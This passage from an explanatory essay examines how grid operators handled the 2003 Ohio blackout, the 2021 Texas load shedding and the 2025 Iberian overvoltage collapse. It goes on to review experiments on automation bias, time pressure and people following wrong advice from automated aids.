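| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star disconnects | The blackout starts to spread too fast for anyone to stop |

At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that people were reporting line trips but the screens weren't updating. In the same minute, the operator of the Perry nuclear plant phoned about voltage swings and said, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive."

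### What the operators could have known

There was no case for disconnecting customers before 15:05, because the investigators' model showed that the grid could still have survived the loss of any one line or generator. But the operators had reason to suspect their alarms. At 14:32 AEP told them about a line trip that should have set off an alarm, so either AEP was mistaken or the alarms were not working. The operators could have checked whether any alarm had come in since 14:14. Looking up the line would not have shown whether the alarms were working, because the line had already reconnected.

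When AEP called a second time, at 15:19, Harding–Chamberlin had been out for 14 minutes, and a search of the screens would have revealed the outage. AEP also had a confirmed record of the earlier trip from its own equipment. FirstEnergy's operator made an omission error when he replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. The lack of alarms was weak evidence, since the alarms had failed before and one employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual. A minute later, AEP's staff made a similar mistake when they dismissed their own correct record as a "fluke".

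After 15:05, the loss of one more major line or a large generator would have pushed other lines past their emergency limits. FirstEnergy had software that could have shown this, and it was probably running, but nobody checked it that afternoon. The operators could not have predicted the next failure from the load on the lines. The three big lines failed at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them.

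AEP had better information but did not find the remedy either. At 15:35 it asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW reduction in power sales across the region to relieve the Star–South Canton line. The investigators calculated that this would have made little difference, and that only substantial load shedding around Cleveland would have worked.

FirstEnergy's inaction is hardest to excuse after 15:45. By then its operators knew they had lost a major line, voltages were falling and their screens were unreliable. The shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. FirstEnergy's written procedures for low voltage and overloads included disconnecting customers, but nobody used them or declared an emergency. When PJM called at 15:56 about Sammis–Star, FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload, and its staff still thought the main trouble was on AEP's system. FirstEnergy's emergency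 rating for the line was also about 22% higher than the one its neighbours used, so a load that alarmed PJM might have looked acceptable to FirstEnergy's staff.

### How large a cut Ohio needed

The investigators modelled load shedding in the Cleveland–Akron area. Cutting 500 MW before 15:41 would have lowered the load on the Star–South Canton line from 91% to 87% of its emergency rating, and cutting 1,000 MW would have lowered it to 81%. The line might still have failed because of the tree beneath it, but the model indicated that the cut would have prevented the later loss of the Sammis–Star line.

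The amount of load that had to be cut grew as more lines failed. Just before 16:05:57 it was 1,500 MW, which would have brought the Sammis–Star line down from 120% of its rating to 101%. The investigators concluded that this could have averted the blackout, although the line would still have been slightly over its limit, leaving no room for error in the model.

A cut of 1,500 MW was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand that afternoon and 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually affected. In the override rule, *p* is the chance of a widespread blackout if nobody cuts load. If harm is measured only in megawatts, the loss avoided, *B*, is about 41 times the harm of a needless cut, *C*. An operator certain to finish in time should then cut if *p* is above about 2.4%, and one with an even chance of finishing should cut if it is above 4.6%. The operators could not have known that the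 blackout would reach New York and Ontario. But even if they had expected to lose only FirstEnergy's 12,080 MW, a cut would have been worthwhile at any *p* above 11%, and by 15:56 the evidence justified a much higher estimate.

It's less clear that they could have finished in time. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its plan relied on sending staff out to operate switches. That might have taken longer than the 10 minutes left after PJM's call, or even the 20 left after the supervisor's warning. Cleveland and Akron had no under-voltage relays to disconnect customers automatically. The investigators thought such relays might have prevented the blackout if they had shed 1,500 MW before Sammis–Star failed.

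Sammis–Star failed when its protection system responded to high current and low voltage as if they were a short circuit. Relays on other lines did the same as power surged around the region, and by 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down. Under-frequency relays cut off roughly 25,000 MW of customer demand in the final minutes. This saved few of the areas that had separated from the wider grid, because power was swinging violently and many generators had disconnected before the cuts could bring demand back in line with supply.

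### Texas, minute by minute

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The grid could import at most 1,220 MW from neighbouring grids. In February 2021, Arctic air froze equipment at power plants while people turned up their heating. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) reconstructs the emergency. FERC is the US federal energy regulator, and NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid.

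ERCOT's operators first used measures that affected only customers who had agreed to them. At 12:15 a.m. on 15 February they called on customers who had contracted to reduce their use by a total of 847 MW in an emergency, and at 1:11 a.m. they called on large users. The frequency returned to its normal range, 59.95 to 60.05 Hz, but generators kept failing. By 1:18 a.m. the reserves that could respond quickly to another failure had fallen below 1,430 MW, ERCOT's criterion for the highest level of emergency. Two minutes later the operators gave the first order to disconnect other customers.

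| Time (a.m.) | Frequency (Hz) | Event | Total cuts ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 | First order, for 1,000 MW | 1,000 |
| 1:26 | 60.001 | Frequency recovers | 1,000 |
| 1:35–1:44 | 59.978 to 59.823 | Generators lose more than 1,500 MW of output | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | Second order, for 1,000 MW | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | Third order, for 3,000 MW, after the loss of another 1,712 MW of generation | 5,000 |
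| 1:51 | Below 59.4 | Nine-minute timers start on many generators | 5,000 |
| 1:54 | 59.304 | Lowest point | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306, then above 59.4 | Fourth order, for 3,500 MW | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | Rising | Fifth order, for 2,000 MW | 10,500 |
| 2:02 | Above 60.0 | Frequency recovers | 10,500 |

Relays would have automatically disconnected 5% of demand if the frequency had fallen to 59.3 Hz. If it had stayed at or below 59.4 Hz for more than nine minutes, many generators could also have disconnected automatically, removing about 17,000 MW, or 28% of the power then being generated.

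Between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, therefore, relays would not disconnect customers, but generators would eventually disconnect themselves. The frequency stayed in this band for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there until about 2:00 a.m., the loss of generators would have lowered the frequency enough to trigger every step of the relays. ERCOT required those steps to cover at least 25% of demand. That share was then about 15,400 MW, which might not have made up for the 17,000 MW of lost generation. The operators' orders addressed a danger that the automatic system was not set up to prevent.

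### How much margin was left

The frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz with 4 minutes and 37 seconds left on the timers. But cuts took time to reduce demand. Recorded demand was 61,469 MW when the operators ordered the 3,000 MW cut at 1:50. It was no lower at 1:55, and by 1:57 it had dropped by about 1,000 MW. If the operators had waited until 1:56 to order that cut, it would probably have taken effect after the timers ran out.

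The lowest frequency was 0.004 Hz above the limit for automatic load shedding. At 1:20 a.m. the frequency had dropped by the same amount in the four seconds after a small 23 MW generator failed, so one more minor failure at 1:54 might have been enough to reach the limit. (Some relays did act slightly early, disconnecting about 276 MW.)

If the frequency had crossed that limit, the relays would have shed about 3,100 MW of load, which might have stopped the decline without a blackout. But FERC and NERC warned that the sudden cut could have sent the frequency too high or raised local voltages enough to disconnect more generators. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, automatic load shedding could not stop a collapse that began with excessive voltage.

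The operators could have kept a wider margin by cutting off more customers at first. Their second order, at 1:45, was for 1,000 MW, although generators had lost more than 1,500 MW in the previous ten minutes. But the frequency was normal until about 1:35, and each extra megawatt meant cutting off the heating in more homes. Starting with small cuts and enlarging them was reasonable while generators were failing slowly, but the cuts nearly failed to keep pace when generators began failing faster.

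### Why Texas operators acted and Ohio operators did not

| | Ohio, 2003 | Texas, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence on display** | Silent alarms, slow screens and phone calls that contradicted them | Falling frequency and shrinking reserves |
| **Authority to disconnect customers** | FirstEnergy's operators had it | ERCOT's operators had it |
| **Rehearsal** | No simulator training for emergencies | Load-shedding drills were typical, but plans assumed much smaller cuts |
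| **Cost of a needless cut** | Up to 1,500 MW on a hot afternoon | 10,500 MW on a freezing night |
| **Time available** | 24 minutes after the third big line failed | 9 minutes once the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz |

The Texas operators had less time and were ordering a much more harmful cut, so neither time pressure nor harm to customers explains why only they acted. A lack of authority does not explain it either, because FirstEnergy's operators had the right to shed load and, under NERC's policies, the responsibility. MISO had less authority because FirstEnergy had not signed its operating agreement, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought MISO should have given instructions anyway.

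The investigators concluded that the operators did not know or understand enough about the state of the grid. In Texas, a few numbers showed both the danger and whether each cut was working, and ERCOT had written down the reserve levels that called for each stage of the emergency. In Ohio, someone had to discover that the alarms had failed, find out which lines were missing, and work out that the remedy was to disconnect customers in Cleveland. FirstEnergy's operators had never practised anything like this. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference came from clearer evidence and how much from rehearsal. But drills in load shedding alone would not have helped operators who did not believe they were in an emergency.

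### Whether Texas counts as a success

Some critics would object that the Texas operators succeeded only at the last minute, after a long failure to prepare. At the worst point, ERCOT had cut off 20,000 MW of customer demand, and the cuts went on for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

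The freeze was also foreseeable. It was the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had endangered the US grid. An industry executive told Utility Dive (2021) that such events could no longer be considered "black swan events", meaning rare surprises. Generating companies still had no common temperature for which they had to prepare their plants. FERC's announcement of the preliminary findings in September 2021 included a description of the outages as a "wake-up call". The inquiry team recommended mandatory standards.

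Poor preparation made the load shedding more harmful. Most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect. Some lost electricity in the cuts and could no longer supply gas to power plants, although the investigators could not determine how much this reduced the fuel supply. Utilities also struggled to rotate the outages, because they had to spare hospitals and other critical customers and keep a quarter of demand available for the automatic relays to cut. Some utilities manually cut the circuits reserved for the relays anyway, which left less protection if the frequency fell again.

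The objection is a good reason not to treat the Texas grid as a model, but it doesn't show that the operators were wrong to cut power. They could not insulate frozen pipes at 1:50 a.m., and the likely alternative was a blackout of the whole grid. In the override rule, preparation changes *C*, the harm of a cut. A utility that has protected its gas suppliers and can rotate outages among neighbourhoods every hour does much less harm when it cuts the same number of megawatts.

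### How the rules changed

In 2003 NERC could write standards but not enforce them. The investigators' main recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, which Congress did in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

Grid operators already had the authority to shed load, so the recommendations focused on making them willing to use it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force asked lawmakers to protect operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they disconnected customers under approved guidelines. It also asked regulators to state publicly that such a cut was not a sign of operator failure, and NERC to define normal, alert and emergency conditions. By 2021 a NERC standard required the companies that run transmission networks to have plans for shedding load manually, and quickly enough to deal with an emergency. The plans also had to limit how many of the circuits reserved for automatic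 relays were used for manual cuts.

In February 2004, NERC ordered at least five days a year of emergency drills with realistic simulations. The investigators also wanted operators and computer staff to practise recognising when the automation had failed. The standard in force in 2021 required organisations responsible for the most critical parts of the grid to train their staff for emergencies on simulators.

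The investigators also called for backup monitoring tools and yearly independent tests of control-room computers. A later NERC standard, TOP-010-1(i), addresses the fault at FirstEnergy by requiring a separate monitor that notifies operators when their alarm software fails.

In June 2021, Texas enacted Senate Bill 3, which requires power companies to prepare their plants for weather emergencies and submit to inspections. It also required state regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical electricity customers. Only facilities that have prepared to operate during weather emergencies can receive that status.

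## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high. Spanish operators had about ten minutes to lower the voltage by hand, but once power plants began to trip, the system collapsed in 27 seconds. Operators in Texas had saved their grid by cutting off customers, but in Spain automatic cuts raised the voltage further.

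More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides on the findings, this was the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

### Voltage, reactive power and shunt reactors

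Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a grid. Spain's main lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Voltage that is too high can damage equipment, so relays disconnect power plants when it exceeds a set limit.

Alternating current keeps changing direction, and coils in motors and transformers store and return energy with each change. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). It does no net work, but according to the Spanish power company Endesa, voltage rises when the grid has too much of it and falls when the grid has too little.

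A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power and so lowers the voltage. Each one is either on or off, and operators in Spain switch most of them by hand.

Transmission lines both supply and absorb reactive power. At voltage *V* and current *I*, the net amount that a line supplies is roughly

*Q* = *B* × *V*² − *X* × *I*²

where *B* and *X* depend on the line's length and construction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a busy line supplies 120 Mvar and absorbs 160. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, or 40 Mvar, and becomes a net supplier of 80. Voltage therefore tends to rise when lines carry less power.

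Spain required its gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants to adjust their reactive power to keep the voltage steady. Wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. At one common setting, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for every megawatt it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 Mvar less, and the voltage rises.

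*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, says that most countries with a lot of wind and solar power gave up this practice 10 to 20 years ago. Iberdrola and Endesa, which have power plants in Spain, paid for the review. It also found that Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling plants for 28 April than for any other day in 2025.

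### How damping two oscillations raised the voltage

Large grids can develop oscillations, in which power surges back and forth between regions and voltage rises and falls with it. If the oscillations grow, parts of the grid can fall out of step and separate. At 12:03 an oscillation with one swing every 1.6 seconds spread across Spain and Portugal. The voltage at some substations dropped to 375 kV, the bottom of the permitted range.

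Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, had agreed with its French counterpart on a protocol for oscillations. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), its operators connected extra lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW and set a direct-current link to send France a constant 1,000 MW. They also disconnected shunt reactors because the voltage was low.

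The oscillation returned at 12:16, and the operators disconnected more reactors. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, with one swing every five seconds. The operators connected more lines, cut exports to France by another 500 MW and cut exports to Portugal by 545 MW. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, a 2026 technical paper, reports that they connected 11 lines.

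Nearly all of these steps raised the voltage. The extra lines supplied reactive power, the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed it, and the smaller exports left lines carrying less current. The choice of plants made the problem worse. To cut exports, Red Eléctrica accepted the cheapest offers to reduce output, which came mainly from solar plants in the south. Power from these plants crosses many lines on its way to France, so reducing their output lowered the load on many lines. The plants also absorbed less reactive power.

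The panel judged that the measures successfully damped the oscillations. Red Eléctrica was right to treat the oscillations as urgent, but its own account casts some doubt on what ended the one at 12:03. The company traced that oscillation to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz, probably with a faulty controller, and says it stopped when the plant steadied. Connecting lines helps when distant generators swing against each other, but it doesn't correct a fault in a plant's controller.

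EPRI warns that a protocol for natural oscillations may not work on oscillations forced by a single device. It also asks why Spain did not start hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use to damp oscillations and which can also control voltage. Starting them might have avoided the trade-off between the two, although EPRI did not establish which plants were available.

### How long the operators had

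By 12:22 the oscillations were dying out and the voltage was rising. The operators began to reconnect shunt reactors. Red Eléctrica also asked for a gas plant in the south to help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:22 | Voltage starts to rise, and operators begin reconnecting reactors |
| 12:30 | Voltage is within Spanish limits but still rising |
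| 12:32:00 | A faster rise begins as large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW and smaller ones reduce output or disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation that was absorbing 165 Mvar |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW trip near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing another 928 MW trip in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
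| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link disconnects, and the grid collapses |

Each trip removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and tripped more plants.

The operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E. The other 42% was available, but they could not connect it in time. The national figure may understate the problem in the south, where the first plants tripped and where EPRI found that many reactors were still disconnected as the voltage rose.

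The operators' record shows roughly how fast they could switch equipment. In one ten-minute period that day, they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current links. Those 24 actions averaged one every 25 seconds. At that pace, they could have completed 24 actions between 12:22 and 12:32, two in the 57 seconds before the Granada trip, and one between that trip and the collapse.

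*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's conclusion that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. By then, only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage. If people could have prevented the blackout, they would have had to act before 12:32.

At 12:30 the operators had less reason to connect more reactors than it seems in hindsight. Every voltage reading was still within the range that Red Eléctrica had to maintain. Connecting a reactor takes little effort and is reversible, which favours doing it even when the danger seems small. But low voltage had been the problem three times since noon, and with more reactors connected, another oscillation could have taken the voltage below its lower limit.

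The operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power that the grid needed and what generators were providing, according to pv magazine's account of the panel's report. They could see that the voltage was rising, but not how little capacity remained to stop it.

Shortly after 11:04 on the morning of the blackout, the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations, and two railway transformers tripped although the voltage on the main grid was within limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a prelude to what might have happened elsewhere. EPRI criticises the operators for not running the grid more cautiously after the morning's overvoltages. It raises the possibility of "normalization of deviance", in which people stop reacting to violations that have caused no harm before.

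EPRI also notes that the operators made more than 100 switching actions that morning. Software that checks whether a grid could survive the next failure typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so a burst of switching can leave operators relying on outdated results. Operators normally pause between actions to see their effect. Reconnecting the reactors faster would have given them more margin but even less time to check the effect of each step.

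### Why the voltage limit gave little warning

Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some plants could therefore disconnect as soon as the voltage passed Spain's grid limit, and the rest could do so once it was more than 5 kV above that limit.

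In some places the voltage rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. At half a kilovolt per second, a margin of 5 kV lasts ten seconds. If the limit were 420 kV and plants stayed connected up to 440 kV, operators would have 40 seconds, perhaps enough to switch one reactor. A single trip could also use up the 5 kV margin at once. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage there jumped from about 418 to 424 kV.

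The panel wants Spain to adopt the 420 kV limit, which would make operators act earlier. But the lower limit would not have warned them about Granada, where the voltage on the main grid was only 417.9 kV when the transformer tripped.

The relay there responded to the voltage on the plant's side of the transformer. Transformers can adjust the voltage ratio between their two sides, but only in steps and after a delay. Red Eléctrica thinks the Granada transformer was still set to compensate for the earlier low voltage, so the voltage on the plant's side rose too high while the grid's side looked normal. The panel also found that many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

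Operators therefore need to know the voltage at the relays as well as on the main lines. Albustami and Taha have developed a method that calculates, for each possible next event, whether any relay would trip before voltage controls could respond. They tested it in simulations, including one of a large grid that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. It flagged every event that caused a further trip within the period they examined. The method needs data on relays inside power plants, and where the data are missing, it marks the plant as not confirmed safe.

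Europe's official scale for classifying grid incidents also suits slower events, since high voltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The earlier oscillations did not violate any of the scale's criteria either.

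### Why automatic load shedding failed

As plants disconnected, the frequency fell from its normal 50 Hz. At 49.5 Hz, relays cut off about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants. They cut another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz and began disconnecting other customers at 49 Hz. The panel found that the relays worked as designed.

Under-frequency relays correct a shortage of generation, but in Spain high voltage was causing the shortage. Each time the relays disconnected customers, the lines carried less power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. Red Eléctrica says the disconnections spread the voltage problem from the south of the country to the north. An operator who had copied the Texas response by disconnecting customers at 12:32 would probably have hastened the collapse.

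The direct-current link made the shortage worse. Operators had set it to a constant flow to damp the oscillations, so it kept sending 1,000 MW to France while Spain was running out of power.

The panel's simulations do not support critics of renewable energy who blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with more inertia. The way wind and solar plants controlled their reactive power did matter, but it depended on rules and settings that Spain could have changed.

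### Automating the shunt reactors

According to Power Magazine's summary, the panel recommended that grid operators control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious proposal to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach.

Automatic switching would remove the time operators need to notice a voltage rise, choose a reactor and send the command. In the 57 seconds before the Granada trip, automatic equipment could have connected many reactors at once. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. EPRI disagrees with Red Eléctrica on many points, but it also considers automatic switching effective and notes that Spain had little of it.

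It is hard to choose the voltage at which a reactor should switch. A relay set to act at 420 kV would not have connected a reactor at the Granada substation before the first trip. Voltages peaked at around 412 kV during the oscillations, so a setting that ignored those peaks but acted before the trip would have had to be within a band of about 6 kV. That band could be identified only afterwards, and it combines readings from different substations. Spain's grid also often ran at higher voltages, so such a low setting could have made reactors switch constantly.

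Choosing a delay involves a similar compromise. Automatic equipment that reacted within a second might connect and disconnect reactors with every swing of an oscillation. A ten-second delay would prevent this, but the voltage could rise by 5 kV in that time. Nearby substations might also respond to the same rise at once and pull the voltage too low, unless engineers gave them different delays.

A wrong measurement could also make an automatic controller act wrongly, as it did on the 737 MAX. During the collapse, a line near Madrid disconnected because a faulty voltage reading made its protection system detect an overvoltage. The line disconnected too late to affect the collapse much, but an automatic reactor with a single faulty sensor could switch at the wrong time even when the grid is running normally. Comparing readings from several sensors would make this less likely.

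Automatic reactors could also hide a growing problem. They would connect one after another to counter rising voltage, keeping it near normal until none were left. An operator who watched only the voltage would see no sign of the problem, much as the pilot of the China Airlines 747 saw an aircraft that the autopilot was still holding nearly level.

Operators would therefore need to monitor each region's remaining capacity, including how much more reactive power its generators could absorb. They could start extra plants when capacity ran low, check that sensors agreed, and block automatic switching that was making an oscillation worse. Those decisions take minutes or hours, which suits people better than trying to act faster than relays. The panel also recommended real-time displays of reactive power margins and alarms that account for rapid changes in voltage.

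Even fast switching would adjust the voltage only in steps, because each reactor can only be on or off. A STATCOM, an electronic device that supplies or absorbs reactive power, responds within a few hundred milliseconds. Central and southern Spain had none, so only conventional generators could respond quickly there. The panel recommended that generators, including wind and solar plants, adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage wherever possible. This might help more than automating the reactors, because plants that had been adding to the voltage swings would instead reduce them.

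### Red Eléctrica's defence

Red Eléctrica maintains that it "did not fail". In its response to the panel's report, Red Eléctrica (2026) argued that no breach or conduct of its own could have caused the blackout, and that its planning had met every safety criterion. Those criteria cover only a single failure, but the company counted at least nine generation disconnections that should not have happened.

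Red Eléctrica also blamed conventional plants that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Panel members from outside the company ran simulations in which these plants absorbed more, and the blackout did not occur. Red Eléctrica (2025) said its own reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous control that generators were supposed to provide.

Much of this agrees with the panel's findings. The causes the panel listed include ineffective voltage control by conventional generators and the loss of generators that had been absorbing reactive power. It also found that several large generators had met their reactive power requirement less than 75% of the time.

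But the panel also listed the manual operation of shunt reactors, which Red Eléctrica controls, and operators' failure to reconnect all of them. The company is right that reactors cannot adjust continuously, but that does not explain why 42% of their capacity was idle after ten minutes of rising voltage. The better explanation is that operators had just disconnected those reactors to counter low voltage and had no measurement that showed how urgently they needed to reconnect them.

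Red Eléctrica also reads too much into the report by treating it as clearing the company. The panel said it did not intend to assign responsibility or liability and left that to the authorities in each country. The fact that it did not find the company in breach of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the company ran the grid well.

The count of nine improper disconnections is also open to some dispute. Red Eléctrica included the plants near Badajoz that tripped at 12:33:16 because it believed the voltage there was within limits. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, one substation recorded 435.4 kV, just above the Spanish limit. The panel cautioned that losing the plant might already have affected that voltage, so the reading cannot show whether the plant tripped too early.

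### Data centres disconnect in Virginia

On 22 July 2026, equipment disconnecting from the grid in the United States also raised the voltage and set off further disconnections, but this equipment was consuming power. At 07:56, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia led data centres to switch to their own backup generators. Wharton (2026), an engineer at the regional grid operator PJM, called it the largest such transfer PJM had experienced.

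According to PJM, the grid first lost 2,970 MW of demand. This raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW of data centres disconnected in response. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two losses. Utility Dive reported that demand across the PJM region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or 3.8%.

When a grid loses demand, it has too much generation and its frequency rises. The Virginia event therefore did not trigger the under-frequency load shedding that added to Spain's overvoltage, and PJM's grid kept running.

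In a smaller event in 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centres disconnected and the voltage reached 7% above normal. Operators removed capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, to bring it back down. NERC found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected them, according to Power Magazine. PJM is now considering rules that would require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances.

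## Experiments on wrong advice and time pressure

FirstEnergy's operators took silent alarms to mean that their lines were working, and a Patriot crew trusted a symbol that marked a friendly aircraft as a missile. Such accidents show that people trust automation when it is wrong, but not how often, because nobody investigates the days when an operator noticed the mistake. Psychologists have measured the rate by giving many people the same wrong advice. People often follow it, even when the right answer is on the screen. It is less clear whether time pressure makes them follow it more.

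### Students with perfect gauges

In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a simple simulated aircraft. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge moved into a red zone. They had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal.

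Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

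The aid still improved the students' overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. Students with the aid got about 11 more right than students without it on the 88 events it handled properly, but about six fewer right on the 12 where it failed. The aid would therefore have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the other 88. This is quite possible in a real plant, since automation tends to fail in situations its designers did not foresee.

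The students thought the aid gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed it. But those who felt it had relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka's group also asked whether people who follow wrong instructions fail to check the other evidence, or check it and discount it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The researchers told them how reliable each source was. The students usually chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not check the other evidence. This conclusion fits the flight task, but the students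 in the imagined emergency had no time limit and no joystick to distract them.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

In a 1998 study, Mosier's group tested professional pilots in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) says the researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could help them recognise an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false fire warning, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

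The same pilots later said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their actions had contradicted this view, so it is hard to argue that they had weighed the evidence and chosen to be cautious. Aviation Today reported that in a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

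Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found in *Automation Bias* that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected signs that had not been there. An accident investigator who asks a crew whether they checked the other instruments may therefore get a sincere but false answer.

### Whether a second person or accountability helps

Skitka's group tested whether two people watching the same instruments catch more mistakes than one. They compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same flight task. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

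On average, the participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. This may be partly because the students had to solve multiplication problems and had not trained as crews. But real co-pilots and control room operators also have other work, so employers cannot assume that adding a person adds an independent check.

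The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students who learned that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students who learned that they must check followed 3.31, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who also heard about automation bias and the errors it causes followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that no training reduced omission errors. Unlike a wrong instruction, a missed event gives a trained person no reminder to check.

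In the airline-pilot study, making some pilots accountable for their decisions did not significantly improve their performance. Mosier and colleagues found in a later analysis of the data that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Because of this ambiguity and because the pattern emerged only in the later analysis, it is weak support for telling operators that they will be blamed.

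### The conflict over time pressure

People in a hurry might be expected to rely more on automation because checking it takes time. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found this in a simulated drone mission in which people looked for targets with an automatic aid. Participants with less time depended more on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. The researchers suggested time pressure as a possible remedy for people who ignore good advice.

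In two experiments reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants screened X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds each, some with an automated aid and some without. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Rieger and Manzey's main results are about accuracy, and a fall in accuracy does not show whether people followed the aid more or less. A hurried person may copy more of the aid's mistakes, or may reject good advice after a poor look at the image. Researchers have to measure reliance directly to distinguish the two. Later researchers, however, have cited these experiments as evidence that people rely less on automation when they are short of time.

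### Measuring reliance among pathology experts

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of wrong advice and time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from an AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half the images against a ten-second countdown.

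The reliance measure compares how far an expert moved from the first estimate with how far the final estimate still was from the AI's. If *I* is the expert's initial estimate, *A* the AI's advice and *F* the final estimate, then

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *I*| + |*F* − *A*|)

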